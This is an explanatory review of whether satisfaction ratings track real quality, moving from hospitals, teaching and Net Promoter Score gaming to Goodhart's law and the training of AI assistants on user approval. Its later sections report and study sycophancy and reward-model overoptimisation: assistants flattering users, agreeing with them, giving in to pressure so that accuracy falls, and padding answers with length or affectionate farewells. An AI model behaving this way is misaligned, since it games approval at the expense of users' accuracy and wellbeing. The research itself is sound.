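*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* grouped patients by primary care doctor and found that groups that received more low-value care, meaning services with little expected benefit, did not give better ratings. They also reported more late-running appointments, possibly because doctors in overstretched practices order tests instead of taking time to think. The ratings result is direct evidence against Fenton's explanation that unnecessary care makes patients happy, but doesn't rule that explanation out because this study was also correlational.

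### Better-rated hospitals

Satisfaction looks more informative when researchers compare hospitals. The main difficulty is that hospitals treat different patients, and a hospital in a wealthy suburb may have happy patients who would have survived anywhere. Doyle, Graves and Gruber (2017), in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, addressed this by comparing patients picked up by different ambulance companies. Companies serving the same area tend to prefer different hospitals, so where a patient goes depends partly on which company responds, which has little to do with how ill the patient is.

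Patients did better when ambulances took them to higher-scoring hospitals. Doyle and colleagues estimated that an improvement of two standard deviations in a combined quality score reduces deaths and readmissions by about 15%. That figure is not for satisfaction alone, but the researchers also tested satisfaction scores, and The Incidental Economist's *Finding the signal in the noise of hospital quality metrics* quotes Doyle naming these scores among the useful measures. Because the choice of hospital was close to random, this is stronger evidence than any of the patient surveys. It shows that patients are safer at well-rated hospitals, but not that a hospital would save lives by raising its rating.

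Other hospital studies had similar findings. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review, cites a finding by Boulding and colleagues that higher satisfaction with inpatient care was associated with fewer readmissions within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a study by Tsai and colleagues in which Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at better-rated hospitals. This differs from Fenton's study, in which satisfied patients had higher costs.

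Over time, reviews of the wider literature have found less consistent links between patient experience and quality of care. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (2013) covered 55 studies and found consistent positive links with safety and effectiveness. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* concludes that hospitals and doctors face no inherent trade-off between pleasing patients and treating them well. But *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of safety, of which only seven found consistent positive links, six found none and 17 had mixed results.

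King and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, and none of the 30 studies was a randomised trial. However, none linked worse experience with better safety. If experience and safety were unrelated, a few of the many comparisons should have been significantly negative by chance. A small positive relationship is therefore the most likely explanation, unless researchers left negative results unpublished.

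Results can be positive for hospitals even when they are not for individual patients, because averaging patients' ratings, like averaging customers' ratings of a company, removes much of the difference between cheerful and gloomy people. The remaining differences are more likely to come from the hospital, for example from how many nurses it employs.

### Student ratings and what students learn

Ratings are easier to test at universities than at hospitals, because universities can give every student the same exam. But students usually choose their professors, so a popular professor may attract better students. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its required courses.

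All calculus professors at the academy used the same syllabus and exam. One professor marked the first question for every student, another marked the second, and so on, so lenient marking couldn't give a professor's own students an advantage. Students also had to take later mathematics and engineering courses that built on calculus. Carrell and West could therefore measure how much each professor improved results both in calculus and in those later courses.

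Professors' ranks for student ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with their ranks for students' results in calculus and −0.31 with their ranks for results in the later courses. Students of highly rated professors tended to do well in the exam and then worse afterwards. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth for student ratings. Even higher student ratings of how much they had learned went with worse later results.

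Students of more experienced professors did worse in calculus but better later. Carrell and West suggest that some professors may have taught narrowly to the exam, which they had seen in advance, while more experienced ones taught the subject more broadly. Another possibility is that students who got a disappointing mark in calculus worked harder the following year.

The negative correlation is less certain than the rankings suggest. Professors' rankings by calculus results and by later results had a correlation of −0.68, but the variances in the researchers' main statistical model imply only about −0.15, which they could not distinguish from zero. The differences between professors were also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by about 5% of a standard deviation, which hardly any student could notice. The safest conclusion is that professors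 whose teaching helped students later did not get higher ratings for it. Establishing that they got lower ratings for it would take a similar study elsewhere.

Most other researchers have compared ratings with final exam marks in the same course. They look at many sections of one course, each with its own instructor, and check whether sections with higher ratings also have higher marks. Defenders of student ratings rely heavily on Cohen (1981), who averaged 68 such studies and found a correlation of 0.43.

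*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) argues that small studies had inflated this average. Cohen gave every study equal weight, although some had only five sections. At that size, a correlation must be at least about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to have very large correlations. One study of five psychology sections found a correlation of 0.89, and another of five sections by the same researcher found −0.80. The largest study, with 190 sections, found 0.04.

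When Uttl and colleagues limited Cohen's studies to those with at least 30 sections, the correlation fell to 0.27. In their own, larger collection it was 0.16 or 0.23, depending on how they weighted the studies, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to be published only when their results are striking. They conclude that ratings and learning "are not related". That is a little too strong, because the size of the correction depends on assumptions about which studies went unpublished. A correlation between zero and 0.2 fits the evidence better. At 0.2, the higher-rated of two instructors would have the better exam results about 56% of the time, which is similar to the figure for products on Amazon.

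Defenders of ratings also have arguments that don't depend on Cohen's average. Students see far more of a professor's teaching than any inspector could, and ratings cost little to collect and give students a say. Teaching also has aims that exams don't measure. Carrell and West cite Hoffmann and Oreopoulos (2009), who found that professors' ratings affected whether students dropped a course and whether they took more courses in the subject. A professor who persuades students to continue has done something valuable, but the Air Force Academy study could not detect this because its students had no choice about continuing. These are good reasons to ask students for their opinions and use the answers to improve a course, but weaker reasons to decide promotions by average rating.

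### Who leaves a rating

All these comparisons also depend on who responds. Full-year response rates in the survey that Jerant and colleagues used fell from 65.8% to 47.7% between 2000 and 2015. King and colleagues found that many studies of patient experience include little information about the people who didn't answer. Universities usually hand out rating forms in the last few weeks of a course, when the students who disliked it most may already have dropped out.

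Online reviews also overrepresent people with strong feelings, who are more likely to make the effort to write one. For example, if one in ten buyers who would give a product 1 or 5 stars writes a review, but only one in fifty of those who would give it 4 stars does, the first group is five times as likely to be counted in the product's average rating.

| Product | Would give 1 star | Would give 4 stars | Would give 5 stars | Average of all buyers | Average of reviews |
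|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 800 | 100 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| B | 200 | 400 | 400 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The buyers of both products are equally satisfied on average, but B has the higher average rating online, even though twice as many of its buyers hated it. More reviews would make these averages more precise without correcting the error. Chatbot developers have the same problem, since most users never react to most responses.

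Ratings also crowd near the top of the scale. The typical patient in Fenton and colleagues' survey reported above-average satisfaction, which happens when most people give high ratings and a few give very low ones. If a buyer gives 5 stars to anything that works, an adequate product and an excellent one get the same rating. Crowded ratings can still be used to identify the worst products or doctors, but they are much less useful for choosing among good ones. Sellers make the crowding worse when they press customers for top ratings.

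### When ratings track quality

Even if all raters were honest and all of them responded, they could judge only what they can see. Their ratings would track overall quality only to the extent that visible and hidden qualities are correlated. Suppose raters judge the visible part perfectly, and the hidden part matters three times as much to the outcome.

| Correlation between visible and hidden quality | Correlation between rating and overall quality |
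|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.32 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 |

Hospitals are probably closest to the first row. Nurses on a well-staffed ward have time to answer patients' questions and to notice when someone is getting worse, so patients who judge only how well their questions are answered will often be right about the monitoring too. The calculus courses may be closer to the last row, because a professor who spends an hour preparing students for the exam can't spend that hour on ideas they will need next year.

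Real ratings are noisier than this, so the correlations would be closer to zero. Collecting more ratings reduces the noise, but it doesn't help raters see the part of quality that is hidden from them. A million parents' ratings of a car seat would still be a poor guide to crash protection, unless the companies that make convenient seats also tend to make safe ones.

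## What changes when a score becomes a target

A company that pays its staff for high scores assumes that whatever they do to raise the score will also help its customers or its profits. Staff usually have several ways to raise a score, and some of these help neither customers nor profits.

### Pay tied to survey scores

LearningRx, a US tutoring company, used to base its tutors' bonuses on students' test results. According to CNNMoney, it then switched to each tutor's NPS. Tutors who scored 90 or more received a bonus of 20% of base pay, those who scored 70 to 89 received up to 10%, and those below 70 received no bonus. CNNMoney thought the system seemed to be working, because the company's overall NPS had risen from 70 to 72. A rise that small could easily be sampling error unless several thousand customers answered each survey. Even a real rise would show only that customers gave higher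 scores, so the students' test results would have been a better check on whether the system worked.

In Forrester research cited by CX Dive, a trade news site, half of customer-experience leaders said their firms paid employees for hitting NPS targets. The health insurer Cigna now ties its top executives' pay to the score.

In Harvard Business Review's *The dangers of linking pay to customer feedback*, Rob Markey, who wrote a book about the NPS with Reichheld, describes how staff respond to such incentives. A shop assistant circled the survey invitation on some customers' receipts, and Markey implies that she chose the happy ones. A car salesman told him that he could lose his bonus and his access to the best cars over a single answer below 10. Some branches of Enterprise Rent-A-Car were rumoured to change a digit or two in unhappy customers' phone numbers so that interviewers couldn't reach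 them. The company treats this as grounds for dismissal. Bain calls the salesman's appeal "survey begging" and blames the bosses who design the incentives. Dawes points out that it can happen with any satisfaction survey.

A little gaming can change a score a great deal. In the earlier example, a company's NPS rose from 30 to 44 when half of its 20 detractors left. It would rise just as much if staff kept those 10 people out of the survey, and it would rise to 45 if staff persuaded half of the 30 passives to answer 9 as a favour. Neither tactic makes any customer happier, but a manager who sees only the score can't know that. Markey's anecdotes show how gaming works, but not how much it distorts a typical score.

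Paying for ratings can also do damage when everyone is honest. *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (Fay and Kozehgaran, 2025) models an employee who divides effort between things customers notice, such as friendliness, and technical work they can't judge. Such pay can draw effort away from the technical work. However, the model implies that surveys may be more valuable in businesses such as car repair, where hidden quality matters most. A mechanic who already repairs brakes properly may need to be only slightly friendlier to satisfy the customer. This result assumes that employees do the hidden work out of concern for the customer, so a company whose staff lack that motive can't rely on it.

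Reichheld told CX Dive that tying pay to NPS would "destroy the business in 95% of the cases". He makes an exception for senior executives whose scores the company compares with those of its competitors. But Markey thinks most companies should eventually link pay to customer feedback, including for front-line staff, once they have a stable measure and know how to prevent gaming. He says Enterprise managed this after years of refining its methods.

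### Ratings that rise without better work

Customers can inflate a score without any pressure from staff. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The share of workers who received a five-star rating grew from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for short-term home rentals.

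Ratings may have risen partly because the work improved, so the researchers needed another measure of satisfaction. They trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The average rating had risen from 3.96 stars to 4.86, but the later comments would have earned only 4.25 stars by the earlier standard. About two-thirds of the rise was therefore inflation. For example, employers who called a worker's output "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If employers' comments also became more generous, the true inflation was larger.

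For a while the marketplace also asked employers for a private rating, which it promised not to show anyone. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% gave four stars or more in public. In June 2014 the marketplace changed the private question to the NPS question, which asked how likely the employer was to recommend the worker. In March 2015 it began publishing each worker's average answer. The scores immediately started rising, while the written comments hardly changed.

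Employers remained anonymous after the change, so they had little reason to fear retaliation. Filippas and colleagues think that many didn't want to harm a worker's prospects. The average effect was only about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, though the gap was still growing when the data ended. The marketplace made the change for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. Still, the result is unusually direct evidence that people answer the recommendation question differently once the answer has consequences.

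Inflated ratings can still be informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to data from eBay, where most sellers have almost perfect records. In the model, 25 transactions are enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. But eBay's ratings, like others that cluster near the top of the scale, are better for spotting bad sellers than for choosing among good ones.

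Sellers can also get good ratings by cutting their prices. *Harvesting Ratings* models price competition in which customers rate value for money, so a newcomer with a poor product may charge a low price to collect good ratings for later. Buyers can't tell whether those ratings came from the quality or the discount.

### Earned growth

*Net Promoter 3.0* (Harvard Business Review, 2021), by Reichheld, Darci Darnell and Maureen Burns, acknowledges many of these problems. It describes staff who plead for a 10, businesses that offer free oil changes in return for one, and companies that never survey customers whose claims they have refused. Many firms then publish their scores without saying whom they asked or how many people replied. The article calls the results "vanity statistics" and blames inexperienced practitioners for linking front-line bonuses to the NPS. But half of the leaders in Forrester's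 research reported this practice, so inexperience seems unlikely to be the full explanation.

The authors proposed a second measure, earned growth, which comes from a company's accounts. Forrester's *Earned Growth* describes it as the revenue growth that comes from returning customers and the people they refer:

earned growth = net revenue retention + earned new customers − 100%

WARC's *Beyond NPS* defines net revenue retention as this year's revenue from last year's customers, divided by last year's total revenue. Earned new customers is this year's revenue from new customers who came through recommendations, divided by the same total. Earned growth is the sum of the two percentages minus 100%. Suppose a company had revenue of $100 million last year. This year it receives $95 million from the same customers, $12 million from new customers who came through recommendations and $13 million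 from those who came through advertising. Its revenue has grown by 20%, but its earned growth is 95% + 12% − 100%, or 7%.

A salesman can't raise earned growth by begging customers for a 10. But a company's accounts show who paid but not why they came, so the company has to ask new customers or track referrals in some other way. A manager whose bonus depends on earned growth will be tempted to count doubtful cases as referrals. The consultant John Goodman raises a different objection in *NPS and customer experience*, arguing that a company-wide total doesn't show managers which problem to fix.

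According to The FS Forum's *Net Promoter System creator on his new key metric*, the idea for earned growth came from First Republic, a US bank with very loyal customers. Regulators seized the bank in 2023 and sold it to JPMorgan Chase. Watermark Consulting's *The Limits Of Customer Love* (2023) blames poor risk management and argues that the collapse does not weaken the case for pleasing customers. That argument is fair, but managers who looked only at customer loyalty and earned growth could easily have missed the danger.

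### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that any observed statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control events. The familiar version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording Goodhart's idea and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

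Several different things can go wrong, and they have different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate them.

The mildest problem is noise, because the highest scores are partly due to luck. Suppose a company has 100 equally good branches, each with a true NPS of 30, and surveys 100 customers of each. The top branch will score about 50 by chance. A manager who rewards that branch wastes the bonus, and its score will probably fall the following year, but customers are no worse off.

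El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the result depends on how often the measure differs greatly from the goal. Choosing higher scores is likely to remain safe if very large gaps are rare, but if they are fairly common, the highest scores may come mostly from error.

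A correlation can also fail outside the range of the data. Suppose most patients' requests are sensible, and doctors who agree to more of them get higher ratings and give slightly better care. A doctor who agrees to every request to maximize their rating will eventually prescribe addictive painkillers to people who don't need them. The original data could not have shown this, because no doctor in it behaved that way.

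Finally, people can raise a score without improving what it measures. A teacher can do this by changing pupils' marks, and the Enterprise branches allegedly did something similar with phone numbers. It can also happen without anyone intending to cheat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that a reward model may learn to favour length if informative answers tend to be long. Training will then produce longer answers that are no more informative. A Meta assistant trained on users' heart reactions began to add affectionate farewells.

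More data would reduce the noise in satisfaction scores, but it wouldn't stop staff from begging customers for high ones. Similarly, a company can stop its staff from choosing whom to survey and still be wrong about what happens at scores it has never seen.

### What medical researchers require of a substitute measure

A medical trial that counts deaths or strokes may take years, so researchers often use a quicker measure, called a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

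The statistician Ross Prentice proposed an influential test for surrogates, which *Informed decision‐making* explains. The surrogate must predict the outcome that matters, and it must also capture the treatment's entire effect on that outcome. If S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment a patient received, this means that

risk of the outcome, given S and Z = risk of the outcome, given S alone

For example, among patients with the same blood pressure, those who took a drug must have the same risk of a stroke as those who did not. If the drug also causes or prevents strokes in some other way, blood pressure fails the test. A correlation between blood pressure and strokes meets only the requirement that the surrogate predict the outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

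A trial of heart drugs showed the danger of relying on a correlation. People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have certain extra heartbeats, but when the trial began, nobody knew whether suppressing those beats with drugs would reduce the risk, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989). Researchers randomly assigned patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), as NEJM Journal Watch reports.

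Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, so they must have harmed patients in some other way.

One way to get better evidence is to compare many trials, which *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls trial-level surrogacy. Researchers check whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most. Similarly, if AI developers had measured approval and benefit for thirty changes to an assistant, they could check whether the changes that raised approval most also helped users most. A correlation across thousands of individual responses can't show this.

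### A worked example

The same paradox can occur when a developer trains an assistant on approval. Suppose the responses in an assistant's logs differ in quality, Q, and flattery, F. Approval, S, also depends on random noise, e, such as the user's mood. Flattery pleases users but does them more harm than an equal amount of quality does them good. Approval and the benefit to the user, V, are

S = Q + F + e

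V = Q − 1.5F

Quality has a standard deviation of 1, flattery 0.3 and noise 1, and the three are independent. The covariance of approval and benefit is 1² − 1.5 × 0.3², or 0.865. Their standard deviations are about 1.45 and 1.10, so their correlation is 0.865 / (1.45 × 1.10), or about 0.55, well above the 0.35 that MeasuringU found between NPS and later growth. Flattery differs little between most responses in the logs and accounts for only 4% of the variation in approval, so an analyst could easily overlook it.

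If training adds 2 units of flattery to every response and no quality, approval rises by 2 and benefit falls by 3. An analyst using the correlation in the logs would have expected benefit to rise by about 0.8. That forecast would be right on average for existing responses with approval 2 units above the mean, because much of their extra approval would come from quality. It fails here because training raised approval through flattery alone.

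To detect the problem, the developer would have to compare the benefit from the old version with the benefit from the new one. Checking the correlation again after training would not reveal it, because every response has the same extra flattery, so approval and benefit still correlate at 0.55 within the new logs. The example therefore differs from Goodhart's original wording, in which the pattern breaks down.

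*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, and treated cases must do no worse than untreated cases with the same surrogate value. In the example, training violates the third condition. A response from the trained assistant gives on average 3.8 units less benefit than an equally popular response from the original, because more of its approval comes from flattery.

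If training raises approval by adding both quality and flattery, users still benefit if less than 40% of the gain in approval comes from flattery. The figure of 1.5 is also invented. If flattery neither helped nor harmed users, training would raise approval by 2 and leave their benefit unchanged.

### How far assistants resemble companies

Companies and AI developers both reward whatever raises the score, including things the rater likes but would be better off without. This is a good reason to expect that training on approval could go wrong, but the two settings differ so much that the comparison is little help in estimating how often it does.

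Companies and RLHF developers differ in how precisely they can pursue a score. A company that surveys 100 customers a quarter has a margin of error of about 15 points on its NPS, so a manager can't tell whether a small change in how staff greet people made any difference. An RLHF developer may be able to detect much smaller effects. Suppose a compliment at the start of an answer raises the chance that people prefer it from 50% to 52%. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, but with 100,000 it is about 0.3. Managers also change a business slowly, while training makes many small updates towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Noise and delay therefore limit how thoroughly anyone can exploit customer surveys.

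Employees rated by satisfaction scores often have other reasons to do good work. A mechanic may care whether the brakes hold, or fear a lawsuit if they don't. An AI assistant may also have learned to be accurate from other parts of its training, but rewarding approval does not by itself protect accuracy.

The growth studies compare whole companies, while a reward model must rank responses to the same prompt. Those responses may differ much less in quality than responses across all the logs. If the standard deviation of quality in the worked example falls from 1 to 0.3, the correlation between approval and benefit falls from 0.55 to about −0.08. A signal that works well across a whole product can therefore be useless for choosing between two answers to one question. Side-by-side comparisons remove some of the noise, because the same person in the same mood judges both answers, but that doesn't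 help if the answers differ mainly in how flattering they are.

Ratings of AI assistants should inflate less than ratings of people. Filippas and colleagues argue that ratings inflate most when raters feel they might hurt someone, and that ratings of products inflate less. Few users will give a chatbot a thumbs-up to avoid harming it. Votes between two responses can't inflate in this way, because users have to choose one over the other.

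The most important difference is that a company wants revenue, while an assistant should benefit its user. A customer who comes back because the staff flattered him is a success for the company, but a user who returns to an assistant every day for reassurance may be worse off. Even perfect evidence that satisfaction predicts retention would show only that approval is good for the developer's business. Measuring earned growth would not solve this problem, since it would count that user's subscription, and those of any friends he recruited, as earned.

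### Using a weak signal

A weak signal can still be useful. In the worked example, if all the quantities are normally distributed, choosing among existing responses by approval gives 55% of the improvement that choosing by benefit would give. Few developers can measure benefit for every response, so 55% may be much better than what they could achieve otherwise.

Combining user approval with another signal can work better. Suppose experts also rate each response, and their rating depends on quality plus separate noise with a standard deviation of 1. The expert rating alone correlates with benefit at 0.64, and the sum of the expert rating and user approval correlates at 0.69. A unit of quality now raises the combined score twice as much as a unit of flattery, which helps if training can easily increase either one. But if quality is hard to improve, training can still raise the combined score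 by adding flattery. To remove that incentive, the developer has to subtract more than one point for each unit of flattery, and the tool that measures flattery may miss some kinds of it.

Developers can also limit how strongly they optimize for approval. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that typical outputs stay within the range where a measure works, while "optimizing too hard" moves them outside it. Suppose light training in the worked example mainly makes the best existing kinds of response more common, so it adds about 11 units of quality for each unit of flattery. Once approval has risen by 1, the assistant can't improve its quality any further, so all later gains in approval come from flattery.

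| Rise in approval | Added quality | Added flattery | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 | +0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | +0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.58 | +0.04 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 1.08 | −0.71 |

Users end up better off than before if training stops halfway, but worse off if it runs to the end. Developers commonly try to limit this harm by adding a penalty for changing the assistant too much. That can work, but the right size for the penalty depends on how soon the assistant runs out of ways to improve its quality. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) constructs a case in which a system scores well on a proxy that correlates with the true goal but does worse on the goal than the system it started from. Approval rises in every row of the table, so a developer would need a separate measure of benefit to know when to stop.

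## Randomised experiments on what users approve of

The worked example assumed that flattery pleases users and harms them. Researchers can test both assumptions by randomly assigning people to different versions of an assistant. Most of these experiments have tested sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Users usually rate an assistant that takes their side higher than one that criticises them. The evidence that sycophancy harms users is weaker, and ratings don't keep rising as an assistant becomes more sycophantic.

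### Why random assignment matters

It is hard to tell from an assistant's logs whether agreement causes approval. If users are right about most of the opinions they state, and a good assistant agrees with them when they are, then most responses that agree will be accurate, and users may like them for their accuracy. People who want reassurance may also phrase their questions to get it, and may give high ratings whether or not the assistant agrees with them.

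If researchers randomly choose who gets the agreeable version of an assistant, the two groups will on average be alike in everything else, including how often they are right. Any difference in ratings too large to be due to chance must then come from the assistant. Researchers can also measure a second outcome in the same people, such as whether they intend to apologise to a friend, to see whether the agreeable version moves approval and benefit in opposite directions.

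But random assignment can't separate features that change together. An assistant instructed to agree may also write more warmly, and users may be responding to the warmth.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on disputes between people. In the first, 804 people in the US imagined themselves in one of four situations from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. In each situation, the forum had decided that the person who posted it had behaved badly, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had said they hadn't. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum.

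In the second experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. A longer version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Science* in March 2026 under the same title. It added an experiment in which 801 people read the hypothetical situations. Some were told that the reply came from a person, and others that it came from an AI.

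The table gives the difference that the sycophantic version made to average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Hypothetical, 804 people | Hypothetical, 801 people | Live chat, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

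In the two original experiments, people rated the sycophantic version's responses about 9% higher and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. They were 28% less willing to repair the conflict in the hypothetical experiment and 10% less willing in the live one.

The difference in approval is small, considering that one chatbot had defended people for eight rounds and the other had condemned them. The published confidence interval implies that individual quality ratings in the live chat had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so if we pick one user of each version at random, the user of the sycophantic one will give the higher rating only about 59% of the time. But an A/B test with 400 users in each group would have shown a clear advantage for the sycophantic version, and a developer who measured only ratings would have released it without learning that it made people less willing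 to apologise.

It is harder to say whether those people were worse off. In the hypothetical situations, the forum's verdict provides an outside standard, though it reflects the views of one online community. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and the critical chatbot had instructions to find fault with everyone, including participants who may have had nothing to apologise for.

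The experiments also had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues report that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The gap in willingness to repair could therefore come from flattery making people less willing to apologise, criticism making them more willing, or both.

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although an apology in an experiment has no consequences for the person making it. The 13% increase in intended use is weaker evidence about behaviour, because people stated their intentions just after the conversation and the researchers didn't check whether they came back. Customers' stated intentions have often predicted their later behaviour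 poorly.

Participants who thought the reply came from an AI rated it lower than those who thought it came from a person, but its bad advice influenced both groups' views of the conflict about equally. Developers therefore can't assume that poorly rated responses have little effect.

### Comparisons with a neutral assistant

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Two of the researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, had also worked on the earlier experiments. The team built a neutral assistant that offered several perspectives without taking a side, and used a second pass by the model to remove any leftover praise. They also built a challenging assistant that questioned the user's views.

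In one of their studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the other two were chosen by about 25% and 20%, but doesn't show which of them was more popular.

These shares give a rough idea of what a reward model might learn from such choices. If people choose among three assistants by the same rule that reward models use for pairs, they would choose the sycophantic assistant over the runner-up about 69% of the time. A reward model that fitted those choices would score the sycophantic assistant's responses about 0.8 higher than the runner-up's. That difference is a strong incentive for sycophancy, even though almost half of the participants preferred one of the other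 two assistants.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, users rated the sycophantic assistant well above the neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but about the same for practical information.

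In the longest study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to a group with no assigned assistant. Those assigned an assistant were asked to have 12 conversations with it about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where users might be acting unwisely, so agreeing with them was probably riskier than in ordinary use.

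Users of the sycophantic assistant consistently found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it, so their approval wasn't just due to novelty. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral assistant.

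The 0.19-point gap is small. A randomly chosen user of the neutral assistant would be more satisfied with their human contact than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time. Sycophancy had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt others understood them, or their intellectual humility (their willingness to accept that they might be wrong). The researchers had registered satisfaction with human contact in advance as an exploratory outcome, so this result needs replication more than a result on a main outcome would.

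Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic assistant raised people's standards for feeling understood. Users of the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic one. This fits the data, but the researchers randomised which assistant people used, not how understood they felt, so something else about the sycophantic conversations could have changed both that feeling and people's satisfaction.

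They also ran an experiment with 1,099 people on how sycophancy affects users' views of someone they are in conflict with. One conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral assistant. This gives some support to the idea that criticism caused part of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The evidence is indirect, because someone can become less willing to apologise without blaming the other person more.

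### Adding sycophancy to an ordinary assistant

A neutral assistant helps isolate the effect of agreement, but most developers start from an assistant that already agrees a good deal. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included one of these, an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, and compared it with three versions of the same model that had them. The objective version had to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version could raise concerns gently, and the very sycophantic version had to avoid telling users they were wrong.

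The researchers first tested how accurately the versions answered a benchmark called TruthfulQA while a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. They then had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Another 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the ordinary version | Average improvement in emails |
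|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | −0.64 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | −0.17 | 0.32 |
| Very sycophantic | 8.7% | −0.12 | 0.24 |

Satisfaction is on a 5-point scale and email quality is on a scale from 0 to 5. The satisfaction differences are statistically adjusted. Those for the two sycophantic versions are calculated from each version's published difference from the objective version. Before adjustment, average satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the ordinary one.

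The four versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions when nobody argued with them, so the differences in accuracy came from giving in to pressure. Users were clearly less satisfied with the objective version, which gave in least. But the two sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one for satisfaction, respect or trust, and their estimated satisfaction scores were slightly lower.

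One explanation is that the ordinary version was already sycophantic enough for users. On three sets of opinion questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, whereas an assistant that ignored that view would agree about half the time. Users may dislike criticism but gain little from extra praise once it stops. If so, training on approval would make a blunt assistant more agreeable, but the incentive to agree more would weaken as the assistant approached the ordinary version. With only about 50 people per version, though, the study could easily have missed a small advantage for extra sycophancy.

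If the result holds, satisfaction scores would be a poor way to detect a loss of accuracy. An ordinary assistant's accuracy could fall from 59.6% to 8.7% under pressure while its satisfaction score hardly changed.

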